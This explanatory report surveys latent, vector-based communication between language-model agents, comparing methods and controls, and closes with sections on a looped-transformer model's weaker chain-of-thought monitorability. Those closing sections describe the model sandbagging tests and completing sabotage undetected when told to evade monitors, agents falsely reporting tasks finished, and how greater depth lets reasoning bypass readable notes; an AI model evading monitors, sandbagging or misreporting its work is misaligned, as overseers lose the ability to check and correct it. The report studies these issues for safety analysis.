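Chen and colleagues estimate that dense alignment from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-4B took less than a quarter as much computation as text, not counting the adapter and the transfer. But its messages were 27 to 30 MB, compared with 3 to 4 kB for text.

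### Entering through the image input

A vision-language model already accepts vectors that don't come from its vocabulary, because it takes in images that way. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Wormhole*, a different team from the one behind XKV, use this entrance for messages between agents. The sender feeds its hidden states back into itself for several steps, and an encoder condenses the resulting vectors into a message of fixed size. The receiver's decoder turns this message into a change Δ to the embeddings of a dummy image:

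X = X̄ + g · Δ

Here X̄ is the embedding of the unchanged dummy image, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the message.

Each model's encoder and decoder train without a partner model. The model reads a short text normally, then receives the same text in a second run only through the image positions. Training brings its hidden state and next-word probabilities in the second run as close as possible to those in the first. All the models then encode the same set of texts, and regression fits linear maps between each model's messages and those of one reference model. The shared texts play a similar role to anchors in relative representations.

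Vision Wormhole was on average 6.0 percentage points more accurate than communicating in text and 1.69 times as fast, across nine benchmarks and six teams of models from four families. It works only with models that accept images.

### How many adapters a group of models needs

An adapter from Qwen to Llama does not work from Llama to Qwen. In a group of n models, each can send to n − 1 others, so connecting every pair in both directions requires n(n − 1) adapters. With a shared space, each model needs only one module that converts its states into that space and one that converts messages back, so the group needs 2n modules.

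| Models | An adapter for each direction, n(n − 1) | Shared space, 2n |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 90 | 20 |
| 50 | 2,450 | 100 |

The shared space requires fewer parts once there are more than three models. Adding an eleventh model would require 20 new adapters if each pair of models is linked directly, but only two new modules with a shared space. Vision Wormhole's count is slightly different, because each model has an encoder and a decoder, and every model except the reference model also has two linear maps. Its count still grows linearly with the number of models.

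A shared format can reduce accuracy. Fu and colleagues tested one for Cache-to-Cache with two senders and two receivers. With a small programming model as the sender, Qwen3-0.6B scored 46.1% through the shared space and 46.9% through an adapter made for that pair. With Qwen3-4B-Base as the sender, the scores were 51.2% through the shared space and 60.7% through the pair's own adapter.

### Training cost, access and scale

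| Method | What developers train | Where the message enters | What another pair requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache-to-Cache | 478 million weights for two small models, in 45 to 54 GPU-hours | Receiver's cache | A new adapter |
| Latent Cache Flow | 19 million weights for the same models, in about 4.5 GPU-hours | Receiver's cache | A new adapter |
| XKV | 76% fewer weights than the extended LCF-X | Receiver's cache | A new adapter |
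| Dense alignment | Roughly 300 million weights between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, in 32,000 steps | Receiver's cache | A new adapter |
| Vision Wormhole | An encoder and a decoder for each model | Receiver's image positions | Nothing new if both models are already in the group |
| CacheFuse | Nothing | Receiver's cache | A new θ, and caches of the same shape |

The training times are not strictly comparable. Cache-to-Cache was about as accurate after 300 steps (7 to 8 GPU-hours) as at the end of training. The figure for dense alignment follows from the dimensions of its networks.

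StateBridge, the method by Peng and colleagues, also avoids training, and it enters at the receiver's input instead of its cache.

All of these methods need access to the internals of both models. The software has to read the sender's cache or hidden states and insert vectors into the receiver, and training the adapters also requires passing gradients through the receiver's layers. A service that accepts and returns only text provides none of this access. The factory could link two openly available models, but would need both companies' cooperation to link their closed models. A company that runs several models of its own already has this access.

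The experiments with Cache-to-Cache and dense alignment used models with up to 14 billion weights. CIPHER linked much larger models, LLaMA-65B and LLaMA2-70B, but those two share a tokenizer. Fu and colleagues found that larger receivers gained less from Cache-to-Cache, because they performed better alone and their knowledge already overlapped more with the sender's.

According to the XKV paper by Liu and colleagues, deployed agents communicate almost exclusively in natural language. But some work on latent links has commercial aims. Rossi and colleagues have filed a provisional US patent application for Latent Cache Flow.

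## Whether the receiver uses the message's content

If the claims agent receives the log reader's cache and then enters the right date on the warranty form, it may have found the date in the cache, but it may also have guessed, or the adapter may improve its answers whatever the cache contains. In Fu and colleagues' own tests of Cache-to-Cache, most of the receiver's improvement also appeared when the sender was a copy of the receiver with nothing to add, which raises doubt about how much the receiver uses the cache's content.

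### Capacity, encoding, influence and use

Capacity is how much information a message could hold. Liu estimates that a latent message has roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times the capacity of text per step. The estimate is based on the size of the vectors, so a cache of random numbers would have the same capacity as a cache of the maintenance log.

What a message encodes depends on the sender, and researchers usually test it by training a probe to recover some fact from the message. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* reports that in a system of four agents, the hidden states revealed almost perfectly the type of task and which agent had produced them. The receiver's instructions already specify the task, so the information about the task is of little use to it. Most of the space available in the hidden states was effectively unused.

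A message can also encode a useful fact that the receiver does not use. Zhang and Emu measure a message's influence by comparing the receiver's next-token probabilities with and without it. In their tests, this influence varied by several orders of magnitude and was a poor guide to accuracy. Some messages that barely changed the first token's probabilities came with higher accuracy on competition maths, while large changes on easier benchmarks did not reliably come with any improvement.

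The last question is whether the receiver does better because the message is about this pump's log rather than some other text. A higher score doesn't settle this, because connecting a sender can raise the score in other ways. The receiver may do more computation, the adapter may have learned in training to improve the receiver's answers regardless of the message, and any cache from the same kind of task may steer the receiver towards a suitable format.

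### The mismatched-message control

Researchers can separate these effects by swapping messages. The software runs the sender on every test question, stores the messages, and then gives the receiver a message that belongs to a different question. The receiver, the adapter and the prompt stay the same. The mismatched messages are as well-formed as the right ones, since they come from the same sender through the same channel. If A stands for accuracy, then

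A_right − A_none = (A_mismatched − A_none) + (A_right − A_mismatched)

The first bracket is the effect of receiving any message at all, and the second is the effect of the message's content. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the claims agent fills in 50 of 100 forms correctly without a message, 62 with the right log's cache, and 61 with the cache of another pump's log. Communication appears to add 12 correct forms, but the log's content accounts for only one of them.

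The difference in accuracy between right and mismatched messages can also overstate the benefit of the right message. If a mismatched message says the other pump failed on a Thursday, the claims agent may write "Thursday" on a form where it would otherwise have guessed or left the answer blank. Mismatched messages can then make the agent less accurate than it would be with no message, and the difference includes this harm. A careful test therefore also includes a condition with either no message or an irrelevant one.

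### When only the sender has the facts

*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) ran this control on three published systems. It used invented facts, which the receiver could not already know or work out. For each question, the software generated a registry of four entries, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel", from random seven-letter strings. The sender read the registry. The receiver saw only a question that named one signal word and asked which of four entities, labelled A to D, kept it. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

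All three systems used Qwen3-8B as the receiver. LatentMAS places the sender's whole cache in front of the receiver's, and its sender was another copy of Qwen3-8B. KVComm transfers only selected layers of the cache, 11 of 36 in this test. Cache-to-Cache used the adapter its developers released for a Qwen2.5-7B sender. The table pools three runs of 500 questions for each condition.

| What the receiver gets | LatentMAS | KVComm | Cache-to-Cache |
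|---|---|---|---|
| Cache of the right registry | 100% | 31.6% | 23.0% |
| Cache of an irrelevant registry | 24.3% | 23.8% | 21.3% |
| Cache of another question's registry | 11.1% | 22.6% | 22.7% |
| Cache with every number set to zero | 1.8% | 24.3% | 6.0% |
| Registry as text | 100% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

With LatentMAS, the receiver answered all 500 questions correctly in every run. With an irrelevant registry, which had the same format but lacked the information needed to answer the question, it scored between 23.4% and 25.2%. When it received another question's registry, about 64% of its answers were the ones that would have been right for that other question. The result held for four more models from three families, although Mistral-Nemo-12B reached only 84% to 86% with the cache, compared with almost 100% with text. It also held when Cheng and colleagues wrote the invented facts as short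 paragraphs instead of a list.

KVComm transferred some content, but far less than LatentMAS. Its lead over mismatched caches was 7 to 11 points in every run. For Cache-to-Cache the lead was 2.0, 0.6 and −1.8 points in the three runs, so the test detected no transfer. However, Cache-to-Cache is designed for two models that have read the same text, which was not the case in this test. Cheng and colleagues therefore don't claim that Cache-to-Cache's benchmark gains are spurious.

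Two other experiments with private facts used different channels. In one, Deng and colleagues blanked out the answer in the receiver's passage. When they also blanked it out in the sender's passage, the receiver's score with the sender's cache fell from 55.5% to 18.5%, about what it scored with no useful message. After training, the score fell from 69.5% to 20.0%. The receiver therefore got the answers from the sender's cache.

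This worked only between very similar models. With a GPT-Neo sender, the Qwen receiver scored 8.0% or less, no better than the control. A connection trained on the receiver's own caches did not work with a programming variant of the same Qwen model. More senders also made the task harder. When only one of eight caches contained the answer, the trained receiver scored 39.5%, compared with about 23% when none did.

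Deng and colleagues also give an example where the control weakens a result. One of their trained systems for passing hidden states scored 67.7%, but it still scored 30.0% with hidden states from a different question, well above the 19% expected without help. They attribute much of the 67.7% to answers the system produced regardless of the source, and give more credit to a version that scored 45.4% with the right states and 6.9% with the wrong ones.

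Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, extended the test to diffusion language models, which start from a masked text and revise it over several passes instead of writing one token after another. Their message is tiny, four vectors of 128 numbers each, and a trained adapter produces and reads it. The experiments covered three tasks:

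| Task | No message | Right message | Mismatched message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of invented facts, small model | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% |
| One agent knows which code to fetch, the other has the codes | 9.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| QASC science questions, one supporting fact per agent | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% |

In the first task, changing the sender's fact made the receiver choose the answer that matched the new fact in 72.9% of cases, which is more direct evidence that it uses the content than an accuracy score. On QASC, most of the reported content effect of 34.0 points comes from the harm done by mismatched messages. Compared with sending no message, the right message raised the score by 8.2 points and a mismatched one lowered it by 25.8. Mismatched messages were probably so damaging because training had taught the sender's part of the adapter to preserve the answer label, and a message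 with the wrong label points to a wrong option.

Timing also affected the results. On QASC, a single message just before the receiver answered gave 87.8%, better than four exchanges during processing. Gazzaev and colleagues suspect that early messages interfere with each agent while it is still interpreting its own fact. In the code-fetching task, a single late message gave only 10.8%, because the second agent cannot look up the code until it learns which one the first agent needs.

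### When the receiver could answer alone

Most benchmarks for latent communication give every agent the whole question. Cheng and colleagues tested LatentMAS under these conditions on GSM8K, ARC-Challenge and the medical exam questions of MedQA, with five runs of 500 questions each. Before seeing any results, they decided to count an effect of less than 2.8 percentage points in either direction as not meaningful, basing this margin on the 2.8% average gain over text that Zou and colleagues had reported. They then used an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out a larger effect.

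| Model and benchmark | Right cache | Mismatched cache | Difference (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 90.8% | 89.2% | +1.5 (+1.1 to +2.0) |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 93.7% | 93.7% | 0.0 (−1.0 to +1.0) |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 96.6% | 97.0% | −0.4 (−1.1 to +0.4) |
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 75.2% | 74.8% | +0.4 (−1.3 to +2.1) |
| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | 93.6% | 94.0% | −0.4 (−1.1 to +0.2) |

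All seven combinations of Qwen3 models and benchmarks passed the equivalence test, including two that the table omits. Only Qwen3-4B on GSM8K showed a benefit from the right cache, and it was small. Mistral-Nemo-12B showed no detectable benefit, but the data were not precise enough to establish equivalence.

The margin is generous, because the gain behind it seems to be only about 1.5 points, and an effect of that size could pass the test. The intervals are more informative, and for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge they exclude a benefit of 1.5 points. The receiver probably did not ignore the cache, because replacing it with random numbers reduced accuracy to nearly zero on every benchmark.

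The MedQA results show how a weaker control can mislead. Replacing the cache with zeros lowered the receiver's score by 14.7 points, and from that result alone, a researcher might conclude that communication helps a lot. But replacing it with the cache from another medical question lowered the score by only 0.4 points. The zeros themselves may have caused some of the 14.7-point drop. A key of zeros has an attention score of zero, but it still receives a share of the attention weight, and its value adds nothing. A run without any cache would have helped to separate the harm from the zeros from any real benefit of communication.

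Zhang and Emu's audit of LatentMAS included runs in which the receiver got a message about a different problem. The table splits the change in accuracy, in percentage points, into the part that remains in those runs and the part due to the message's content.

| Benchmark | Model | Total change | With another problem's message | Due to content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
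| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen3-4B | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-4B kept more than half of its 15-point gain when the message was about a different problem. On GSM8K, the total change was almost zero because two larger effects cancelled each other out. Both effects changed sign with the larger model.

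The samples are small. The 15 points amount to nine problems out of 60 in a single run, and the 95% interval for the content effect runs from 0.42 to 12.50 points. Zhang and Emu also set a one-point margin for calling an effect negligible, and their data never met it.

On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B scored 10 points higher with the sender's message than with one it generated for itself. Its own message about the right problem was therefore no better than no message, while the sender's message about a wrong problem raised its score by 8 points. With only 40 problems, this odd result could be chance, or the sender's messages may help for some reason other than their content, such as the agents' different instructions.

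For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the two audits estimated the content effect at 5.17 and 1.5 points. The estimates agree in direction, and Cheng and colleagues' is based on far more data. But they took their questions from the GSM8K training set, which the models may have partly memorised, and a receiver that has memorised an answer doesn't need a message. They also did not test MATH-500, where the receiver fails more often on its own and a sender has more room to help.

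### What Cache-to-Cache adds, and Draft-KV's alternative

*Draft-KV* (Wu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested Cache-to-Cache on shared questions, the setting Fu and colleagues designed it for. With the released adapter from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B, the receiver gained 12.3 to 15.4 points on three benchmarks. The content effect was −0.5, 0.0 and +0.4 points, so the receiver would have done about as well with a cache from an unrelated question. LatentMAS gained 4.9 points on ARC-Challenge, of which content accounted for 0.6.

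This is consistent with the null result on private registries, but it may not apply to every version of Cache-to-Cache. With Fu and colleagues' more complex adapter, Qwen3-0.6B scored close to what its sender, Qwen3-4B, scored alone on ARC-Challenge. The receiver could hardly have gained so much without getting information from the sender. Neither team's main results include that version.

Wu and colleagues argue that existing systems send the wrong part of the cache. If both models read the same question, the sender's cache of it contains little that the receiver lacks. In Draft-KV, the sender first writes a draft answer, and the software sends only the keys and values for the draft's tokens. Two matrices per connected layer convert these keys and values, and the receiver reads the result through a separate attention branch that leaves its own cache unchanged. The adapter has 1.05 million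 weights, and Cache-to-Cache's has 348 times as many.

The adapter first learns to let the receiver reproduce a text from the message alone, and then to help it answer questions. In the last stage the loss for each question is

L = N_right + 0.1 · max(0, N_mismatched − N_none − 0.1)

Here N is the receiver's average loss per token on the correct answer when it receives the right message, a mismatched message or no message. The second term applies only when a mismatched message makes the correct answer clearly less likely than no message does. It penalizes an adapter that produces a large content effect by making mismatched messages harmful.

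With Qwen3-8B as the sender and Qwen2.5-0.5B as the receiver, the scores were:

| What the receiver gets | MMLU-Redux, both see the question | HotpotQA, each has part of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the sender | 37.45% | 32.28% |
| The draft as text | 72.05% | 34.59% |
| Right latent message | 78.04% | 42.48% |
| Mismatched latent message | 36.40% | 15.05% |
| (Sender alone) | 75.04% | 35.21% |

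Almost all of the gain on MMLU-Redux depends on the message's content. An experiment with a smaller sender supports the explanation about the draft. When the cache of the question was sent instead of the cache of the draft, the content effect fell from 28.2 points to 0.1 on MMLU-Redux and from 45.9 to 0.2 on ARC-Challenge.

The draft usually contains the sender's answer, so the receiver may often do little more than repeat it. Wu and colleagues reply that on ARC-Challenge the receiver corrected 24.1% of the sender's wrong answers and lost only 1.1% of the right ones. The sender still has to write the draft, though, so Draft-KV loses the time that other latent methods save by not generating text. A bad sender can also make the receiver less accurate. With Qwen3-0.6B as the sender, the receiver's score on HotpotQA fell from 32.28% to 21.91%.

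### Does the extra content beat text?

Even if a message's content helps the receiver, it may not help more than text would. Wenzel (2026), in *Latent Communication Between Language Model Agents*, compared latent messages with text using the features that sparse autoencoders find in a hidden state. Converting a state to text and reading it back in replaced 88% of its features with different ones. A probe correctly identified the concept under discussion 99.4% of the time from the sparse features and 80.4% of the time from text.

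Wenzel expected this loss to matter, but the latent channel matched text and never outperformed it on tasks about concepts in different languages. Adding latent features to a text message did not help either. He concludes that the lost features mostly or completely encode how something is worded, but says harder tasks might give a different result.

Draft-KV beat text in 33 of 35 comparisons on shared questions and in all 14 with divided evidence. The receivers may explain the difference. Wu and colleagues trained the latent connection to produce correct answers, partly on ARC questions, but did not train the text reader. Their smallest receiver also reads text poorly. Given the 8B sender's draft, it scored three points lower on MMLU-Redux than the sender alone, although it could have copied the answer. Beating such a reader doesn't show that the draft's wording left out something important.

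### Private information and shared questions

There is strong evidence that receivers use a latent message's content when it carries private information. The evidence covers several kinds of channel, and in the clearest experiments the receiver's answer changes when the sender's fact changes. However, most of these experiments involve a single short fact, and the perfect scores come from copies of one model or from adapters trained for the task. Transfer between different models ranges from undetectable to nearly complete. For instance, Chen and colleagues' dense alignment let a receiver solve maths problems it had never seen as text.

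When the receiver could answer the questions alone, benchmark gains are mostly not evidence of communication. The content of LatentMAS's messages changed scores on school maths, science and medical questions by about two points at most in the larger audit, and the effect of message content for the released Cache-to-Cache adapter was close to zero. The effect on competition maths is uncertain.

Draft-KV's results on shared questions fit this pattern if "could answer alone" requires ability as well as access to the information. Its small receiver has the whole question but often cannot answer it, so the larger sender's draft still provides something new. The claims agent lacks access because it has not read the maintenance log, so a test on GSM8K would be weak evidence of how much it takes from the log reader's cache.

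## Whether developers will replace text

Most experiments with latent messages use small open models, and the agents that companies deploy still communicate almost exclusively in text. The case for expecting this to change rests on five premises:

1. Text loses information that would help the receiver.
2. Latent channels save time or money.
3. Developers can make their models compatible.
4. Developers adopt what performs better.
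5. Nothing outweighs the gain.

Wherever one of them fails, text survives at least in part.

The best-known forecast of such a change is in AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. In the scenario, a fictional company has thousands of automated researchers by March 2027, and one of the resulting breakthroughs adds a "higher-bandwidth thought process" to its model's written chain of thought, which AI 2027 calls "neuralese recurrence and memory". The passage is about latent reasoning, but the argument for expecting latent messages is similar: text limits how much information can be passed on, a channel that carries more makes the system more capable, and a company under competitive pressure will use it.

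### What text loses

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, make the theoretical case that text is a poor medium for agents. When a sender writes a message, it converts its internal state h into a text f(h). Many different states lead to the same text, so the receiver cannot recover h and arrives at an estimate ĥ. Zhou and colleagues add up the squared differences over all rounds of a conversation,

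L = Σ E[ ‖h_t − ĥ_t‖² ], summed over all rounds t

and argue that these errors accumulate until the agents' plans and roles drift apart.

This sum is a poor measure of what a developer cares about. It counts every difference between the two states as an error, including differences in wording and differences that ought to exist. The claims agent at the factory, for example, has its own form to fill in and doesn't need an exact copy of the log reader's state. In Wenzel's experiments, text lost most of a hidden state's features, yet the latent channel never outperformed text. The sum also assumes that errors persist from round to round, although an agent can correct them by asking a question or checking the log.

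Zhou and colleagues also cite failures in existing systems, such as agents that repeat confirmations in a loop or report a task as finished when they haven't done it. Latent communication would not obviously fix these. If the sender's internal state wrongly represents the task as finished, a latent message would pass on the same mistake. Zhou and colleagues trace the problem to training, because predicting the next token doesn't teach a model to keep track of roles or of what other agents know. They suggest building new models designed to work with other agents, which is a much bigger step than connecting existing ones.

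Text loses useful information when the sender cannot tell what the receiver will need. If the warranty form also requires the pump's running hours, the sentence about Tuesday doesn't help, but a cache of the whole log might. The sender could also forward the log as text, or the receiver could request the missing figure. In such cases, the choice of channel depends mostly on efficiency.

### What latent messages save

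Liu concludes that latent channels tend to be the better choice only when four conditions hold together. The agents must be tightly coupled, like a planner that feeds directly into an executor. The message must be an intermediate one that no user needs to see. The models must share a latent space or be capable of alignment. Speed must matter enough to limit the design, as in a real-time system or one with very many agents. Even then, the transfer must take less time than it saves, which it may not do if the cache is large and the network is slow.

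The published savings also overstate what many current systems could gain from a new channel. In the text version of LatentMAS, agents pass on their reasoning as written text, so the latent version saves the tokens of both the reasoning and the message. Agents in ordinary use usually send only a short result, without their reasoning. If an agent writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and tool calls and then a 200-token message, replacing the message with vectors removes less than 4% of what the agent writes. To save more, the developer would have to replace the agent's written reasoning too.

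Short messages also keep an agent's context small. Anthropic's subagents return summaries to the main agent, whose context would fill up if it received a cache of everything a subagent had read. To avoid that, a developer would need a compressed latent message, such as Interlat's eight vectors. On unseen tasks, however, Interlat's receiver did slightly worse with those vectors than with no message.

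Developers can get some of the savings without giving up text. Liu describes RelayCaching, a 2026 method for agents that run on the same model. The sender writes an ordinary message, and the receiver reuses more than 80% of the cache that the sender computed while writing it, instead of processing the text from scratch. This cuts the time to the receiver's first word by a factor of up to 4.7. The sender still spends time writing, but the message remains available for anyone to read.

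### Inside one company and between companies

Whether developers can make models compatible depends largely on who owns them. A company with access to its own models' internals can easily make its agents compatible by running them all on the same model. If the models belong to different companies, the provider of a closed model would have to give outsiders access to its internals.

Providers have reasons to refuse to share their models' internal states. Kahn (2026) notes in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …* that the US government and American AI companies have accused Chinese firms of copying models by training on their outputs, including written reasoning. Internal states could give a competitor more to learn from. They can also expose customers' inputs, since researchers have reconstructed a model's input text from its hidden states.

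Companies that want their agents to work together already have standards built around text. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to one another. According to Zhou and colleagues, such protocols add message formats, dialogue turns and callable functions, but still rely on human language to carry the content. A future version could allow messages to include a block of numbers. Two companies using it would also have to agree on the model version, layer, numerical precision and position numbering, and would need an adapter that fits both models.

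| | Inside one company | Between companies |
|---|---|---|
| Access to internal states | The company already has it | Each provider would have to grant it |
| Format | Private, and easy to change | A shared standard |
| Model updates | The company can plan them together | Either side can break the link |
| Readable record | Helps the company's own engineers | Also helps settle who caused an error |

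Updates are a problem in both settings, but a company that controls all its models can handle them better. If every pair of models has an adapter for each direction, replacing one of ten models affects 18 adapters, compared with two modules in a shared latent space. Liu warns that even fine-tuning can make a model's internal states incompatible, so an old adapter may stop working even though the format is unchanged. Written messages remain usable when the models change.

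Engineers also need to find out why a system failed. Liu lists state contamination among the common failures of latent channels. It occurs when old, misdirected or malicious states influence later output, and it can leave no readable trace. A company could store every latent message, but this takes far more space than storing text, and its engineers would still need tools to interpret them. Liu recommends keeping text as a fallback and rejecting damaged messages.

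Latent communication is therefore much more likely to begin inside a company than between companies. Copies of one model running on the same hardware meet most of Liu's conditions and need no adapters. Agents from different companies that negotiate with each other meet few of those conditions, and both companies would probably want a record they can read.

### Models already know text

Language models learn to read and write messages from the human text they train on, but no comparable collection of latent messages exists. *The Specter Of Neuralese*, an Astral Codex Ten essay by a contributor to AI 2027, gives this as the reason companies can't yet let models reason in vectors without limit. In its account, models know how to think in writing largely because people have written down their thoughts.

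The missing training data also means that models need more compute to learn latent messages. When a model trains on text, the correct next token is known at every position, so the software can process all the positions in parallel. A latent message has no known correct vectors, so the model must generate its vectors one after another, and the training signal can come only from their effects.

Without such training, agents that exchange latent messages can perform worse than a single agent. *HyLaT* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways for three agents to debate a question over two rounds, using a Llama model with one billion weights. With an adapted version of LatentMAS, the agents averaged about 38% across eight datasets, compared with 46% for a single agent and 49% for agents that debated in text. Mou and colleagues caution that LatentMAS was designed for a fixed sequence of agents,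 so the result for the adapted version may understate how well the method works.

This advantage for text could shrink. Developers can train models on latent messages after pretraining, as the adapters in Cache-to-Cache and Draft-KV show, and AI 2027 assumes that automated researchers will find better methods. But models already learn to use text in pretraining, so communicating in text takes almost no extra training, and a latent channel is worth adding only if its benefits justify the extra training it needs.

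### HyLaT's mixed messages

Developers can use both text and latent communication. In HyLaT, a protocol Mou and colleagues published in May 2026, every message has a latent part and a written part. The latent part replaces explanations and intermediate reasoning, and the written part contains the answer or decision. At the factory, the claims agent might receive six vectors followed by "The pump failed on Tuesday." A supervisor could read the date but not the reasons for choosing it.

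To produce a message, the model generates a special token that opens the latent part, then feeds its last hidden state back into itself six times. Another special token closes the latent part, and the model continues in ordinary text. The other agents receive both parts as input for the next round.

The agents learn this in two stages. In the first, the model practises alone on questions that come with a written explanation and a short answer, and the software runs each example twice. One run generates six vectors and then predicts the answer, and the other writes out the explanation before the answer. The loss is

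L = α · L_hybrid + β · L_text + γ · L_align

L_hybrid measures errors in the answer that follows the vectors, and L_text measures errors in the full written version. L_align measures the difference between the two runs' hidden states in every layer, at the token just before the answer. Reducing this difference pushes the vectors to leave the model in the same state as the written explanation would, so the text supplies the guidance that latent messages otherwise lack.

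The second stage uses conversations between agents to teach the model to handle vectors from other agents. Agents that skipped this stage produced badly formatted output in 22% of cases and averaged 44% accuracy, lower than a single untrained agent's.

For a fair comparison, Mou and colleagues trained two more versions on the same data, one that communicated only in text and one that used only vectors until the last round. The table gives averages over the eight datasets.

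| How the agents communicate | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (one agent, untrained) | 46.2% | 114 | 1.25 s |
| Text, untrained | 49.5% | 1,248 | 13.15 s |
| Text, trained | 58.4% | 505 | 5.47 s |
| Vectors until the last round, trained | 56.2% | 57 | 0.70 s |
| HyLaT, trained | 57.8% | 72 | 1.47 s |

Training accounts for nearly all of the gain in accuracy over the untrained debate. It also cut the text-only agents' token use by more than half. HyLaT used a seventh as many tokens as the trained text agents and took about a quarter of the time, but was 0.6 points less accurate. A developer with many simple questions to process might well accept that trade.

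It is less clear how much the agents learned from each other's vectors. Accuracy stayed stable when Mou and colleagues added moderate random noise to the vectors, which they attribute to the written answer, since the noise does not affect it. But accuracy would also stay stable if the agents largely ignored the vectors and read only the answers. Testing mismatched messages, or having agents send short answers without vectors, would help distinguish these explanations, but the main comparisons include neither test.

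The written part lets HyLaT agents communicate with agents that use only text, which purely latent methods don't allow. In mixed groups, a higher share of HyLaT agents reduced the number of tokens and improved accuracy. A company could therefore introduce the protocol gradually. For now it would be limited to small models, since Mou and colleagues tested models with one and three billion weights. HyLaT also doesn't work with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models efficiently.

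Liu also regards mixed protocols as a serious option rather than a temporary compromise. They would weaken the case for replacing text entirely, but developers would still have reason to move explanations out of it. HyLaT, for example, keeps an agent's conclusion in readable text but puts the explanation into vectors, so readers lose most of what a longer written message would have told them about why the agent reached that conclusion.

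### Recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra

No leading AI company has confirmed that its agents send each other latent messages, so the best evidence about developers' incentives comes from a related decision. On 1 September 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had built its GPT-6 Astra model with "recurrent depth", also called a looped transformer. Hashim notes that the report relied on an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development". Recurrent depth is a form of latent reasoning, not latent communication, but developers considering it face a similar choice between efficiency and a readable record.

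A looped transformer sends the state for a token through some of its layers several times before it produces the next token. Depth is the number of layer steps in that process. If a layers run once and a block of b layers runs r times, then

depth = a + r · b

In Astral Codex Ten's example, a model with four layers runs its two middle layers three times. The first and last layers run once each, so the depth is 2 + 3 × 2 = 8, the same as an ordinary eight-layer model. The loop adds computing steps without adding weights, so the model can work longer on a problem but has no extra room to store knowledge.

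Depth matters for monitoring because it limits how much a model can compute before it has to write something down. Suppose working out a harmful plan takes 1,000 layer steps. A model with a depth of 100 needs ten passes and leaves nine notes that a monitor could read. At a depth of 200, it needs five passes and leaves four notes. Real reasoning doesn't divide this neatly, but a large enough depth could remove any need for notes.

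Developers have a clear financial reason to consider looped transformers. According to Kahn, studies have found that they can match ordinary transformers with 50% to 90% less computing power, and many business customers complain about the cost of advanced models. But each extra loop takes computation, so a looped model saves money only if it is smaller or writes fewer tokens than an ordinary model with the same performance.

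Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". As Hashim notes, Pachocki didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence, and OpenAI referred back to his post when asked for details. If the figure is right, Astra must still write down much of its reasoning on hard problems, and the label "neuralese" is misleading. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, also questions whether looping has anything to do with hidden chains of thought.

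OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders cannot check Pachocki's comparison, and his figure doesn't commit OpenAI to a limit for later models. Several of the safety experts Kahn consulted worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", other companies might.

### Why Astra is harder to monitor

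Two days after The Information's report, OpenAI released Astra and confirmed that it is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected.

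Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports how well models control their chain of thought, based on more than 13,000 tasks with instructions about how to write it. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instructions in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%.

OpenAI notes that most of these findings come from tests in which it asked the model to evade monitoring. Across its alignment tests, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol did. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in unrelated text, and infers that evasion may be largely confined to tasks that take little reasoning. It found that monitoring has become less reliable, but did not find that Astra routinely evades it.

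The cause is still in dispute. Pachocki said that monitoring was getting harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on 6 September 2026, he gives three reasons. Better pretraining lets models solve more problems without writing down any reasoning. Models are also becoming better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. And their reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages that developers have to supervise, sent to people, tools and other AI systems. This blurs the line between reasoning that developers try to leave alone and output they train to meet certain standards.

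Critics can reply that recurrent depth is designed to let a model do more computation before it writes, so it should reduce the need for written reasoning at least a little. Astra also differs from Sol in general abilities and training, so comparing the two models cannot isolate the effect of recurrent depth. A proper test would be to train two models that differ only in recurrent depth and compare how well monitors work on each.

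A later OpenAI study seems to give architecture a larger role than Pachocki did in September. The Russian business publication Инк reports that OpenAI compared its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and linked the decline to architectural decisions, training methods and efforts to save computation, as well as to growing capabilities. The report doesn't estimate how much each factor contributed, so it doesn't settle the argument about recurrent depth. Инк also reports that in some tests, models with more control over their chain of thought were no better at evading monitors, which is a reason for caution about the figures on control.

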